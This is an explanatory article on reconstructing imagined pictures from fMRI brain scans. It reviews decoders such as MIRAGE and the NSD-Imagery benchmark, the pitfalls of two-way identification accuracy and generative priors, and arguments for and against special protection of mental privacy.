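# Mental privacy and the decoding of imagined pictures from brain scans

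## How can a brain scan show what someone is imagining?

Mental imagery is the picture-like experience of something a person isn't seeing, such as a friend's face recalled with eyes closed. Brain decoding is the attempt to work out from recorded brain activity what someone is seeing, hearing or imagining. It uses a decoder, a model trained to make this guess. Neuroscientists have been applying brain decoding to mental imagery for about twenty years, and they can now turn some brain scans into rough pictures of what a volunteer was imagining.

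Neural data are recorded measurements of the brain or nervous system, though laws define the term differently. Mental privacy is a person's control over whether others learn, or infer from brain data, what is in their mind. How far decoding threatens mental privacy depends partly on how much of each picture came from the brain and how much from the software, which is often hard to tell from the finished picture.

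### What the scanner measures

The main instrument is functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of the field, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) found that every reconstruction of an imagined picture that researchers had scored against an actual image came from fMRI. Scalp electrodes have so far mostly let researchers tell apart categories of imagined content.

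When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there, which changes the magnetic signal that an fMRI scanner records. The signal is therefore an indirect measure of neural activity, and it lags that activity by several seconds. According to *Brain Decoding*, an FAQ from the Gallant Lab, a neuroscience laboratory, fMRI loses much of the information in the underlying activity because its resolution in space and time is modest. Readings also vary from one trial to the next with factors such as blood pressure and breathing.

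The scanner divides the brain into a grid of small cubes called voxels and records one number per voxel at each moment. Even in a very fine scan, a voxel measures about 1.8 millimetres on each side and holds a great many neurons. A decoder therefore receives a list of thousands of these numbers, with no access to the firing of any single cell.

### Classification, identification and reconstruction

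Gallant Lab distinguishes three kinds of decoding, and *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) describes an early landmark for each.

Classification means deciding which of a few possible states a person is in. In 2005 Kamitani and Tong showed volunteers striped patterns and predicted the angle of the stripes from activity in the early visual areas. Each voxel was only slightly biased towards a particular angle, but pooling many voxels gave a reliable prediction.

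Identification means picking the right item from a known list. Kay and colleagues (2008) built a model that predicted how voxels would respond to any photograph. They then compared a volunteer's scan with the predictions for a set of candidate photographs, all new to the model, and found the one the volunteer had seen.

Reconstruction means generating a new picture from brain activity rather than choosing one from a list. Miyawaki and colleagues (2008) used images made of a 10-by-10 grid of patches, each on or off. The grid allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to scan one by one, so they trained small decoders for local pieces of the grid and combined the outputs. After training on 440 random patterns, the system could reproduce letters and geometric shapes that were not in the training set.

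This difference matters for privacy because a classifier with four categories can only return one of those four, which the experimenter chose. A reconstruction method is not limited to preset categories, but it produces a picture even when the scan does not contain enough information to determine one.

### Why training on seen pictures can work

A decoder learns from examples with known answers. Researchers can't check what a volunteer imagined, so they usually train the decoder on scans of people looking at known pictures and then apply it to scans of people imagining, a technique called cross-decoding. This can only work if seeing and imagining produce similar patterns in the brain.

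Imagining a picture produces activity in the visual cortex (the region at the back of the brain that processes sight) that overlaps to a fair extent with the activity from seeing it, although the signals arrive from opposite directions. In seeing, signals travel from the eye to early visual areas, which handle edges and positions, and then to higher visual areas, which respond to whole objects and scenes. In imagining, higher-level brain areas send signals back down. Conscious seeing also involves some of these downward signals, which may explain most of the overlap. *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* reports that the overlap with imagery disappeared when a masking image kept volunteers from consciously seeing the picture.

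The overlap is strongest in the higher areas. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Reddy and colleagues, who trained classifiers on scans of people either seeing or imagining four kinds of object. Classifiers trained on seeing and tested on imagining were right 47% of the time, and those trained on imagining and tested on seeing were right 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Classifiers trained and tested on imagining did about as well, at 50%. In the early areas that map the visual field point by point, only the classifier trained and tested on seeing beat chance.

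Early visual areas are still active during imagery. *Mental Imagery*, a 2015 review, describes a model that uses only the location, orientation and fineness of patterns in an image. Given scans of people imagining works of art, the model picked out the right work among thousands of other images much better than chance, though less accurately than when people were looking at the art.

Imagined pictures are harder to decode than seen ones for several reasons. In *NSD-Imagery*, Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues (2025) note that brain activity has a much lower signal-to-noise ratio during imagery than during seeing, and varies in fewer independent ways. During imagery, locations in the early visual cortex also respond to larger areas of the visual field and to coarser patterns, so fine layout is the hardest to recover. Researchers know when a photograph appears, but not exactly when a mental picture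 forms. People also differ in how vividly they imagine, which *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery*, a 2026 review, links to how closely their brain activity resembles that of seeing.

Researchers have not settled whether the brain encodes imagined pictures in the same way as seen ones, only more weakly, or partly in a different way. If the signal is just weaker, better scans and more repetitions should help existing decoders a lot. If the code differs, decoders will need training on imagery itself. Zhang and colleagues think the evidence suggests a different code in early visual cortex and is compatible with a weaker copy elsewhere. They note that existing datasets would allow a direct test.

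### One decoder, step by step

Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, designed a decoder for imagined pictures but trained it entirely on seen ones.

The training scans come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, described in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Allen et al., 2022). The dataset covers eight people, who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs of natural scenes while being scanned. The MIRAGE team trained a separate model for each of the four people who completed all the scanning sessions, which took about 40 hours per person.

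Next, software converts every photograph into features, which are lists of numbers describing it. These are easier to predict than pixels. One list, 91,168 numbers long, captures layout. Another, with 768 numbers, summarises what the picture shows and comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A third encodes a description of the photograph written by a separate AI model.

Ridge regression then links voxels to features. It is one of the simplest methods in statistics: each predicted feature is a weighted sum of voxel readings, plus a constant. Training finds the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible:

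L(w, b) = ‖Xw + b − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

- X is the table of scan data, with a row for each trial and a column for each voxel. The supplement to *NSD-Imagery* gives 13,000 to 16,000 voxels per volunteer for most decoders of this type.
- y is the table of correct answers, with a row for each trial and a column for each feature of the photograph on the screen.
- w holds the weights, one for every pairing of a voxel with a feature.
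- b holds the constants, one per feature.
- λ (lambda) sets the strength of a penalty on large weights.

The first term adds up the squared gaps between the predictions, Xw + b, and the correct answers. The second penalizes large weights. Without it, a regression with so many voxels and such noisy readings would use large weights to fit noise in the training scans, and would then predict poorly on new ones. The team tried a range of values for λ on the four volunteers whose pictures they did not plan to reconstruct, and chose 100,000, which carried over best to imagery. This number is meaningful only relative to the scale of the data.

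For the test, the same volunteers memorised 18 items: six simple bars and crosses, six complex pictures, and six words such as "banana". They learned a letter for each item. In the imagery runs they saw only the letter and an empty frame, and had three seconds to picture the item inside the frame. They did this 16 times per item, and the researchers averaged the repeats to make the signal clearer.

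The trained weights, now fixed, convert the averaged activity into predicted features. The system uses the layout features to produce a blurry image of 64 by 64 pixels, then sharpens it and raises the contrast. An image generator, Stable Cascade, takes this draft and the predicted picture and text features as input. It is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise in stages, and its output differs on each run. The system uses it to generate 16 candidate images.

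Finally, the system converts each candidate into another kind of feature list, compares that list with the one predicted from the scan, and outputs the candidate whose list is closest. This comparison uses only brain data, not the memorised picture. For the paper's main illustrations, however, the team picked the outputs that scored highest against the memorised picture, and put median and worst cases in the supplement.

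The decoder's central step is a plain regression. When the team replaced it with the neural networks from two earlier decoders, results got worse for both seen and imagined pictures, probably because the more flexible networks had fitted quirks of the training data. Combining text features with image features greatly improved results, especially for imagined pictures, as one would expect if the overlap between imagining and seeing is mostly about meaning. Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) report related evidence in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*. They trained decoders on scans of people viewing pictures and reading descriptions of them, and these could match decoders trained on one format alone.

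### The generative prior

An image generator can add detail that the brain signal did not supply. Suppose a scan shows only that a volunteer is imagining an upright person with water around them. The generator might draw a surfer with a board, spray and a wetsuit, because photographs of people in water often look like that, even though the volunteer may have been imagining a fisherman. The added detail comes from the generative prior, the patterns the generator has already learned from other pictures.

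The training photographs also bias the reconstructions. Kneeland and colleagues report that MIRAGE reconstructs surfers, which are common in the Natural Scenes Dataset, much more successfully than birds, which are rarer. The effect is clearest for the bars and crosses, because the dataset contains only natural scenes. Reconstructions of an imagined bar tend to keep its general structure but fill in the details with seemingly random objects.

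To check how much the prior contributed, the team varied how far the generator could depart from the blurry draft. Giving it more freedom made the pictures look better but did not significantly change how often people matched a reconstruction to the right imagined item. This is decent evidence that the matches come from the brain signal rather than the generator. It does not show that any particular detail is accurate, and a strong generator can produce a convincing picture even from scrambled brain data.

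### Two-way identification accuracy

Reconstructions are usually scored by two-way identification accuracy, which is how often a judge matches a reconstruction to the right picture out of two. Guessing gives 50%. The MIRAGE team used a version of this with 500 online raters. Each rater saw the true picture and two reconstructions, one from a scan for that picture and one from a scan for a different item, and chose the reconstruction closer to the true picture. Both reconstructions came from the same volunteer, decoder and type of item, so the prior had shaped both and could not by itself favour the right one. For imagined items, raters chose correctly about 78% of the time. Other researchers have software make the choice by comparing features.

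A high score can mean less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues work through the case of a decoder that recovers the category of a picture and nothing else. If the test pictures fall into k equal categories, the wrong option shares the right one's category about one time in k, and the judge can then only guess. If q is the chance of a correct choice when the categories differ, then

accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

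With ten categories and q equal to 1, the decoder scores 95% without recovering anything specific to the picture. Drawing both options from one type of item, as the MIRAGE team did, only partly solves this problem. Their complex pictures show quite different things, so a reconstruction with the right general subject could still be scored as correct.

Reconstructions of imagined pictures are also hard to check, because raters compare them with the image the volunteer memorised, and nobody knows how closely the mental picture matched that image. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AVID*, had volunteers close their eyes and imagine scenes from spoken descriptions. They caution against treating the photograph behind each description as the volunteer's exact mental image, and score reconstructions separately against the photograph and against the words. MIRAGE's "banana" has no photograph, so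 raters can judge only whether the result looks like a banana, not whether it looks like the one the volunteer imagined.

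## How much of a person's imagery can be decoded today?

MIRAGE has the best scores on the main benchmark for imagined pictures, and those scores come from four well-practised volunteers recalling items they had memorised. Most evidence on decoding imagery comes from broadly similar experiments, so the conditions matter as much as the scores in judging how much can be decoded.

### The NSD-Imagery test

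In 2025 Kneeland and colleagues released NSD-Imagery, a shared benchmark of 18 memorised items on which MIRAGE was later scored. All eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset returned for one more session in the same 7-tesla scanner, which has more than twice the field strength of the 3-tesla scanners common in research. The six simple items were four bars at different angles and two crosses. The six complex pictures were five photographs and a painting by Kehinde Wiley. After each attempt to imagine an item, the volunteers pressed a button to report whether their mental image was vivid.

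The same people also looked at the pictures in separate runs, so the researchers could compare seeing with imagining. They applied five published decoders to both kinds of scan without retraining any of them on imagery. As with MIRAGE, the decoding covered only the four volunteers with full training data. Then 500 online raters judged the results in the two-way test that the group later used for MIRAGE, with a few easy trials added to catch inattentive raters.

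Correct choices by human raters, in per cent (guessing gives 50%):

| Decoder | Seen pictures | All imagined items | Imagined shapes | Imagined scenes | Imagined words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.2 | 78.3 | 73.9 | 83.2 | 77.7 |
| MindEye1 | 84.3 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 82.3 | 65.7 |
| Brain Diffuser | 80.1 | 74.0 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 71.0 |
| iCNN | 74.5 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| MindEye2 | 83.1 | 57.0 | 50.2 | 64.8 | 55.7 |

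The fifth of the original decoders, by Takagi and Nishimoto, did not beat guessing even on seen pictures.

Only the overall column for imagining includes the words, because they have no picture to look at. On shapes and scenes alone, MIRAGE averages 78.6% for imagined items, MindEye1 76.7% and Brain Diffuser 75.5%. The three are within a point of each other on imagined scenes, so MIRAGE's lead comes mostly from the words and less from the shapes.

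Raters also did slightly better with MIRAGE's pictures of imagined scenes (83.2%) than with its pictures of shapes the volunteers were looking at (80.8%). Kneeland and colleagues had seen the same pattern in some of the older decoders. They infer that a target's lack of resemblance to the training photographs currently limits reconstruction more than its complexity does, and that training on a wider range of pictures would help.

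Scores are much lower when software, rather than people, compares the pictures. When CLIP features are used to choose the closer picture, MIRAGE scores 57.5% on imagined shapes and scenes, and iCNN scores 41.7%, below chance. Some of the gap comes from the test, because the software also compares shapes with scenes, and because scores from only a dozen pictures are volatile. In the MIRAGE paper, Kneeland and colleagues treat the human ratings as the definitive measure. This is reasonable, but the headline figure then depends on what people count as a resemblance.

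### Why the ranking changes

MindEye2 is nearly level with the best decoders on seen pictures and close to guessing on imagined ones. Zhang and colleagues measure such losses with a retention ratio, the share of the above-chance score that survives the move from seeing to imagining:

retention = (imagined − 50) / (seen − 50)

For MIRAGE this is 28.3 / 34.2, or 0.83. For MindEye2 it is 7.0 / 33.1, or 0.21.

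One likely reason MindEye2 does worse on imagined pictures than on seen ones is that it has to predict so many numbers. Its image generator needs a list of 257 × 1,664 numbers, about 428,000, for each picture, while MIRAGE gives its generator an image summary of 768 numbers. During seeing, the brain signal is strong enough to predict the longer list. During imagining, the signal is much weaker, so errors spread through the whole list and the generator receives input unlike its training data. When Kneeland and colleagues put MindEye2's larger features into MIRAGE, its reconstructions of imagined pictures got worse.

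The method of prediction also matters. Inside MIRAGE, the neural networks from two decoders, including MindEye2, did worse than ridge regression. Brain Diffuser, an older system that also uses ridge regression and combines image and text features, keeps 0.80 of its margin. The decoders built on ridge regression also improved more steadily on imagery as the hours of training scans increased.

Zhang and colleagues caution that the change in decoders' rankings between seen and imagined pictures does not prove that the brain encodes imagined pictures differently. A weaker signal alone could produce the same change by hurting some decoders more than others. It is more certain that progress on seen pictures, which accounts for most published results, is a poor guide to progress on imagined ones.

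### Earlier reconstructions

Researchers began with simple patterns. Kneeland and colleagues trace the first reconstruction of imagined pictures from fMRI to Thirion and colleagues, who recovered arrangements of blobs in 2006. Senden and colleagues recovered the shapes of imagined letters in 2019. Horikawa and colleagues decoded categories instead of pictures, predicting which objects people had dreamt of, which *The Autonomous Mind*, an article on the right to freedom of thought, lists among the advances in "brain-reading". In 2019 Guohua Shen and colleagues, who built iCNN, got recognisable pictures of imagined artificial shapes but not of imagined photographs. Koide-Majima and colleagues used the same dataset in 2024 with a stronger generative prior and reported 75.6% two-way accuracy for imagined photographs, against 50.4% for iCNN. Zhang and colleagues advise caution about the comparison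 because each method was judged by its own similarity measure and a later reanalysis raised concerns about selective reporting.

### Recalled videos, spoken scenes and retrained decoders

Some newer work produces text instead of pictures. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six native Japanese speakers while they watched video clips, and again while they recalled the clips after reading a short description of each. Crowd workers had written 20 captions per clip, and a language model turned the captions into lists of features. Horikawa then trained a linear decoder to predict those features from whole-brain activity, using only the scans from viewing.

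To produce a sentence, the program starts from a meaningless placeholder. It hides or inserts words, has a second language model suggest replacements, and keeps the versions whose features are closest to those decoded from the scan. It repeats this 100 times. Horikawa then checked whether the finished text was closer to the captions of the right clip than to those of other clips. Among 100 candidates, the text matched the right clip best about half the time for watched clips, compared with 1% for guessing. For recalled clips, accuracy was close to 40% for the best participants and lower for others.

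Shuffling the words of a description lowered these scores, which suggests that the text captured some information about who did what to whom, as well as what was in the scene. Leaving out the brain's language areas made little difference. Participants had just read a description of the clip, and fMRI signals lag by seconds, so some of the decoded content might come from reading. Text decoded from the reading period was less accurate, and closer to guessing for most participants, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Horikawa calls the method an "interpretive interface" because the wording depends on the language models and the captions as well as on brain activity.

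AVID, a late-2026 dataset, uses spoken descriptions, so participants never had to memorise a picture. Shen and colleagues recorded about 67 hours of 5-tesla scans from nine people, who heard each description twice. The descriptions covered 800 natural scenes and 400 sparse arrangements with stated colours, positions and objects. The dataset is large enough to train decoders directly on imagery.

The results are modest. For natural scenes, software matched the best decoder's reconstructions to the right description about 68% to 71% of the time in two-way tests, where guessing gives 50%. For the sparse arrangements, the four decoders scored between 52% and 57%. The best decoder for each feature got the colour right 36% of the time and the position right 35% of the time, compared with 26% and 20% for guessing. Decoders identified the object 2% to 3% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

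Even the better AVID scores may partly reflect language. Participants understood a sentence and imagined a scene in the same few seconds, so a decoder could pick up the sentence's meaning without detecting anything picture-like. The team removed brain areas that respond to speech sounds but kept language-selective areas in the main analysis, and only about 5% of the measurements came from early visual cortex.

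A third approach adjusts imagery scans to suit an existing decoder. In *Seeing the imagined*, Spera, Boccato and colleagues (2026) used DynaDiff, a decoder for seen pictures that performed near chance on NSD-Imagery. They left DynaDiff unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the imagery scans so that DynaDiff would extract roughly the same features as when a person sees the picture. Its two-way score on CLIP features rose from 48.9% to 59.1%. But the team built its training data around the same memorised items used in the test, which had only 20 trials per person. The network may have partly learned to tell a dozen known items apart, which would not carry over to a new mental picture.

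### The conditions behind the scores

Many of these scores depend on averaging repeated attempts. MIRAGE's scores use 16 repeats per item, and Horikawa's main results use five. Zhang and colleagues found no benchmark score for picture reconstruction from a single attempt. Horikawa did get intelligible text from single trials, so one attempt can carry some usable information. But a passing mental picture occurs once, without a cue to mark when it started, and nobody has published a reconstruction score under those conditions.

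Most volunteers were also recalling something they had learned. Zhang and colleagues separate three situations: holding on to a picture that was on the screen moments ago, recalling one memorised before the session, and generating one from a word or description. In their search, which ended in September 2026, every reconstruction scored against an image was of the second type. Volunteers had already seen five of the six complex pictures in NSD-Imagery repeatedly in earlier sessions, although the decoders had not been trained on them. The problem is worse in studies using scalp electrodes. In the largest public dataset from such studies, volunteers see the picture for four seconds before each four-second period of imagining, so a decoder may be reading brain activity left over from seeing it.

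No study has scored a reconstruction of freely invented imagery against a true image, because no true image exists. Zhang and colleagues suggest some ways around this. Researchers could ask people to imagine new combinations of familiar parts, such as a red circle above a blue square, and build the correct picture without showing it to them. They could ask people to draw or describe what they imagined afterwards. They could also test whether reconstructions of one person's repeated attempts at the same idea resemble each other more than they resemble other people's.

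AVID's sparse arrangements come fairly close to the first suggestion, and the decoders did worst on them. Even with these arrangements, the experimenters chose what the participants should imagine.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the main published scores for reconstructing imagined pictures come from two benchmarks and only eleven participants. AVID adds nine, who reported fairly vivid imagery on a screening questionnaire. Nobody has shown how scores on these benchmarks vary with a person's ability to form mental images, even though NSD-Imagery includes the volunteers' own vividness ratings.

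Chang and colleagues studied people with aphantasia, who cannot voluntarily form mental images. They report that a classifier could tell what these people were trying to imagine from activity in their primary visual cortex as well as it could for other people. However, classifiers trained on brain activity recorded during seeing failed on them. This suggests that a scan can contain decodable information about a picture that the person does not experience, and that a decoder trained in the usual way, on seen pictures, may miss it.

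### Spurious reconstruction

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) found that a generator can make a convincing picture even from scrambled brain data. They studied two decoders for seen pictures, Takagi and Nishimoto's and Brain Diffuser. Both use text features and an image generator, and had produced impressive results on the Natural Scenes Dataset.

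To test Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder, researchers shuffled each voxel's readings across the test pictures, which destroyed any link between a scan and the picture the person had seen. They ran the decoder on the shuffled data, generated five images for each test picture and kept the one closest to that picture, as the original study had done. The results still included convincing matches. Choosing the best of several attempts by comparing them with the correct picture adds information that did not come from the brain. The same caution applies to MIRAGE's main illustrations but not to its 78% score, which came from raters judging a sample of its outputs.

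The second finding was that the training and test pictures in the Natural Scenes Dataset fell into the same clusters. When the researchers mapped the pictures' text features, they found about 40 clusters, most of which a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe. A decoder could therefore do well by working out which cluster a scan belonged to and having the generator draw a typical picture from it.

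The mathematics of ridge regression encourages this. Let y₁ to y_N be the feature lists of the N training examples. Leaving aside the constants, the prediction for a new scan x always takes the form

predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where the weights are m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x, X is the table of training scans and I is the identity matrix. In other words, every prediction is a weighted mixture of the training pictures' features. If those features form a few tight clusters, predictions tend to land near the clusters whatever the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". With thousands of varied photographs the mixtures could in principle reach almost any short feature list, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the restriction is often a strong tendency and not a strict limit.

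The researchers removed one cluster of pictures at a time from training, such as all the skiing pictures, and tested the decoder on that cluster. The predicted features moved to other clusters, and the decoder often named the right cluster 0% of the time. Two-way accuracy still often stayed above 50%, the level expected from guessing. This is a serious weakness in two-way accuracy, the measure most of this field relies on.

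The formula for a decoder that knows only the category, which gave 95% for ten categories, shows why. Even with two categories it gives

(1/2) × 0.5 + (1/2) × 1 = 0.75

A decoder that can tell only whether a picture shows an animal or a building could score 75%.

NSD-Imagery has only six complex pictures. If each one belongs to a different category, a decoder that identified only a picture's category could score 100%. MIRAGE's 83% on imagined scenes could therefore come from decoding the category alone.

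A decoder that could only tell bars from crosses would score about 77% on the six shapes, slightly above MIRAGE's 74%. There are four bars and two crosses. For a bar, the wrong option is another bar three times out of five, and the decoder would have to guess, giving 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 70%. For a cross, the wrong option is the other cross one time in five, giving 90%. The shapes still seem a better test, since telling a vertical bar from a horizontal one takes information about layout. The reconstructions do often seem to follow the angle of the bar, and the NSD-Imagery team argues that this softens the criticism of decoders trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset. Scores for each pair of shapes would be better evidence than the overall figure.

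Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the generators alone, giving each system a picture's true features instead of features predicted from brain scans. This shows the best result each system could achieve. The two text-guided decoders returned pictures with the right subject but visibly different from the original. iCNN, which adjusts an image until its features match the predicted ones, came much closer, and it also held up on a dataset whose test categories did not overlap with the training ones. MIRAGE also relies on text features, so the fine detail in its pictures deserves particular suspicion, especially if a picture is offered as evidence of a memory.

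Decoders may still be able to go beyond their training pictures. In the researchers' simulations, a linear decoder learned to handle new clusters once its training data were varied enough, and the number of training clusters it needed grew only in proportion to the length of the feature list. If this is right, the solution is more varied data, which is expensive to collect but doesn't require a breakthrough.

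### Running the decoder on the wrong scan

The most direct check on a reconstruction is to give the same decoder a scan from a different trial, keep everything else fixed, and see how far the score drops. If it barely drops, the picture came from the prior. Zhang and colleagues propose reporting this drop as a standard figure, which they call neural dependence:

Λ = (score with the right scan) − (score with another trial's scan)

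Dividing Λ by how far the correct scan's score exceeds chance gives the share of above-chance performance that depends on that particular scan.

The share depends on which other trial is used. For example, a decoder might score 80% when the volunteer is picturing a particular dog. If that scan is replaced with one of the volunteer picturing a house, accuracy falls to 50%, so Λ is 30 points and the share is 30/30, or 1. If it is replaced with a scan of the volunteer picturing a different dog, accuracy falls only to 76%, so Λ is 4 points and the share is 4/30, or about 0.13. Most of the decoder's success came from detecting that the picture showed a dog.

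MIRAGE's rating experiment, in which each wrong option came from a scan for another item, was close to the house version of this test, so it does not show how much of the decoded signal went beyond the subject of the picture. Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated their measure on independent data, and even a positive result would not confirm any particular detail in a picture. They reviewed the checks reported in ten imagery studies, and none of the studies that reconstructed pictures included the same-category version. NSD-Imagery's scenes are too different from one another to be of much use for that version. Its bars would work better, since a scan of someone imagining a vertical bar could replace one of someone imagining a horizontal bar.

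## Why might an imagined picture deserve more protection than other personal data?

Even a decoder that recovers only the general subject of an imagined picture reveals something the person had kept private. Law and medicine already treat some personal data, such as health records, with extra care, and several writers think brain data needs even more. The Neurorights Foundation (2024), a campaign group, calls such data "unlike any other data" because it reflects mental processing. Critics call this view neuroexceptionalism, which *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a 2025 review, defines as the belief that brain data is inherently unique, privileged or "true".

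People often treat whether imagined pictures are special and whether brain data is special as the same question. But a scan can show only drowsiness, and a person can tell a friend about a fantasy without being scanned. Some of the arguments below concern the picture and others concern the scan. Most also assume better decoders than today's, which work on cooperative volunteers recalling items they have memorised.

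### The picture may exist nowhere else

Most personal data records something that happened outside a person's head. Banks record purchases, and phone companies record where phones have been. If someone saw a picture, others could have seen it too. Zhang and colleagues write that an imagined picture "need never have entered the world", and conclude that imagery decoding concerns content that is private in a strong sense.

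An imagined picture might deserve more protection because, until the person describes or draws it, nobody else can learn of it, however thoroughly they search. A decoder would create a record where none existed, and the person would no longer be the only one able to disclose the picture. If the decoder got it wrong, they would have no outside record to point to. Zhang and colleagues note that a decoder's output may concern content the person would sincerely deny having imagined, so the record might even show something they never experienced.

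The lack of an outside record can't be the whole explanation, though. An undiagnosed tumour may have left no trace outside the body, but few people would call it more private than a diary for that reason alone. An imagined picture seems to deserve more protection because the person formed it and could have decided whether to express it. The same is true of an unspoken sentence or an opinion that someone keeps quiet, so the argument covers unexpressed thought in general. It also applies only weakly to most experiments so far, in which volunteers recalled photographs and shapes that the researchers had given them.

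### Much imagery comes uninvited

People choose some of what they picture, but much of it is involuntary. Someone who survived a car crash may see it again when they hear brakes. A new parent may picture dropping the baby and be horrified. People don't choose to have their dreams either.

People usually judge one another's character by what they do, choose and endorse. An uninvited image is none of these, so it is poor evidence of what someone wants or plans, and disclosing it exposes them to blame for something they did not choose. It is also hard for them to explain an image they don't know they had. Kamitani and colleagues point out that decoding dreams could reveal experiences people may not remember. *Mental privacy*, a 2025 article on risks and regulation, makes the broader claim that neural signals reflect subconscious and involuntary activity which people may not recognise in themselves.

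A reconstruction could make this kind of misjudgement easier because it shows the image without the person's attitude to it. The parent's horror separates an intrusive image of a falling baby from a wish, but the picture looks the same in both cases.

Professionals already draw conclusions from mental states. Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, mentions that forensic psychiatrists assess sexual interests when they estimate the risk that someone will offend, and that researchers are developing techniques to detect suicidal states so that doctors can intervene. The second example shows a limit to the argument, because repeated images of suicide that a patient never invited may matter a great deal to a doctor. They can be good evidence of distress even if they are poor evidence of intent.

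The argument therefore supports a rule about use more than a rule about access. Nobody should treat a decoded image as proof of character or intent, but a clinician might still have good reason to ask about it. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They say reconstructions are unsuitable as evidence of memory or intent because the best results come from cooperative people, repeated attempts and content chosen in advance. Better decoders could weaken that objection, but the objection about uninvited images would hold even if a decoder were perfect.

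There is little evidence on whether images that come to mind unprompted can be decoded, because volunteers in the reconstruction experiments imagined things on cue. Kamitani and colleagues say that current technology cannot reconstruct detailed dream imagery.

### Control, identity and intimacy

*Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?* (Wajnerman Paz, 2021) connects mental privacy with how people become who they are. It starts from the privacy scholar Alan Westin's definition of privacy as the ability to determine when, how and to what extent others learn about oneself. People exercise this control by thinking about what a piece of information would mean to others and deciding whether to share it, and with whom. A device that read minds would bypass this decision and reveal even what a person had chosen to keep back.

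The psychologist Irwin Altman described privacy as how people regulate the boundary between themselves and others, which he compared to a cell membrane that becomes more or less permeable as needed. People control what they give out and take in, aiming for a level of contact between crowding and isolation. Altman thought the main function of this process was to help people understand themselves.

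Wajnerman Paz combines this with an account of identity by the philosophers Mackenzie and Walker, who draw on Baylis. In their view, someone's identity is a story they create about themselves with other people's help. The person presents the story, others accept or dispute it, and it becomes part of who the person is only when both sides reach some temporary agreement.

Suppose a man has recently become devout and an old friend doubts that the change is real. He could spend more time with people who accept it, tell the friend more about himself to be more convincing, or come to think the friend has a point and revise his own view. Baylis describes all these ways of reaching agreement, and each depends on the man controlling what he reveals or takes in. If the friend could see the fantasies he was trying to leave behind, he would lose much of that control, and the friend's view of who he is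 might prevail before he had settled on his own.

The same reasoning also applies to intimacy, although Wajnerman Paz focuses on identity. Telling a partner about a fantasy is a sign of trust partly because the partner could not have found out otherwise. If anyone could see the fantasy, telling the partner about it would mean much less.

This is a philosophical argument, not a finding about people whose thoughts have been decoded, and Wajnerman Paz claims only that violations of mental privacy may affect how identity forms. The harm would presumably depend on who saw the picture. A reconstruction that stays in a laboratory's files has little effect on how a person and their friends see each other, but one that reaches a spouse or an employer could have a large effect. The argument also applies to a stolen diary, or to a relative who reveals someone's sexuality against their will. However,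 a diarist chose to put the thought into words, whereas a decoder could reach material that had never passed through the filter.

### The mind as a refuge

Ienca and Andorno (2017) open *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* with a scene from John Milton's *Comus*, in which a young woman tells the sorcerer who has bound her to an enchanted chair that he cannot touch the freedom of her mind. They take the line to mean that a person can stay free in their own mind after losing their freedom everywhere else. Others can control a person's body fairly easily, but thoughts and beliefs have mostly been out of reach. Ienca and Andorno argue that brain imaging and related technologies might change this.

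Chandler draws a parallel with the law, which protects private spaces partly because they give people a refuge from being watched and from the conclusions others might draw. People who feel watched at work can go home, and if their home is also watched, perhaps by a controlling partner or the state, they can still think in private. If this is right, mental privacy matters most to people who have the least privacy elsewhere, and each new form of surveillance makes it more valuable.

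The argument suits imagery well, since people often escape where they are by picturing somewhere else. But it covers every kind of private thought, including words. The loss it describes has also barely begun, because nobody can reconstruct what a person imagines while sitting at home, so the argument is best understood as a reason to set limits before the technology improves. Whether people would censor their own imaginations if they feared decoding is a separate question, about freedom of thought.

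### The objection that brain data is not special

Susser and Cabrera (2023), in *Brain Data in Context*, accept that neurotechnology raises serious privacy problems, but think that these problems are, at least for now, the same as those raised by gene sequencing and online surveillance. Their case starts from ordinary life. People constantly work out what others think from their faces, words and behaviour, and hardly anyone objects to this "natural mind reading". Access to other people's minds is therefore nothing new. They then answer the main reasons for thinking that access through the brain is worse:

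- Advocates say that brain data is especially revealing. Susser and Cabrera reply that a recording of brain activity says little about the mind until someone interprets it alongside other measurements. Digital advertisers also claim a special window into hidden preferences, using outward behaviour alone. Leaked Facebook documents described tools that could infer from teenagers' activity when they felt anxious or overwhelmed.
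- Advocates say that brain data is unusually direct. Ienca and Andorno, for example, hold that the information is hard to distinguish from its source, the person's own neural processing. The reply is that people see the signals only after filtering, amplification and other processing, which casts doubt on the idea of direct access.
- Advocates say that nobody can tell what researchers will one day infer from brain data. The reply is that this is equally true of genetic data, and of most personal information once someone combines it with other records.

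The comparison with genetics can also support special protection for brain data. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, a 2024 article, says that some lawyers argue for "genetic exceptionalism" because genes reveal so much about a person and their relatives. It proposes a similar "neurodata exceptionalism" because neurodata represents a model of a person's mind, which others might use to identify past and future conduct. But if both kinds of data need special care, brain data is one sensitive category among several, which is close to the critics' view.

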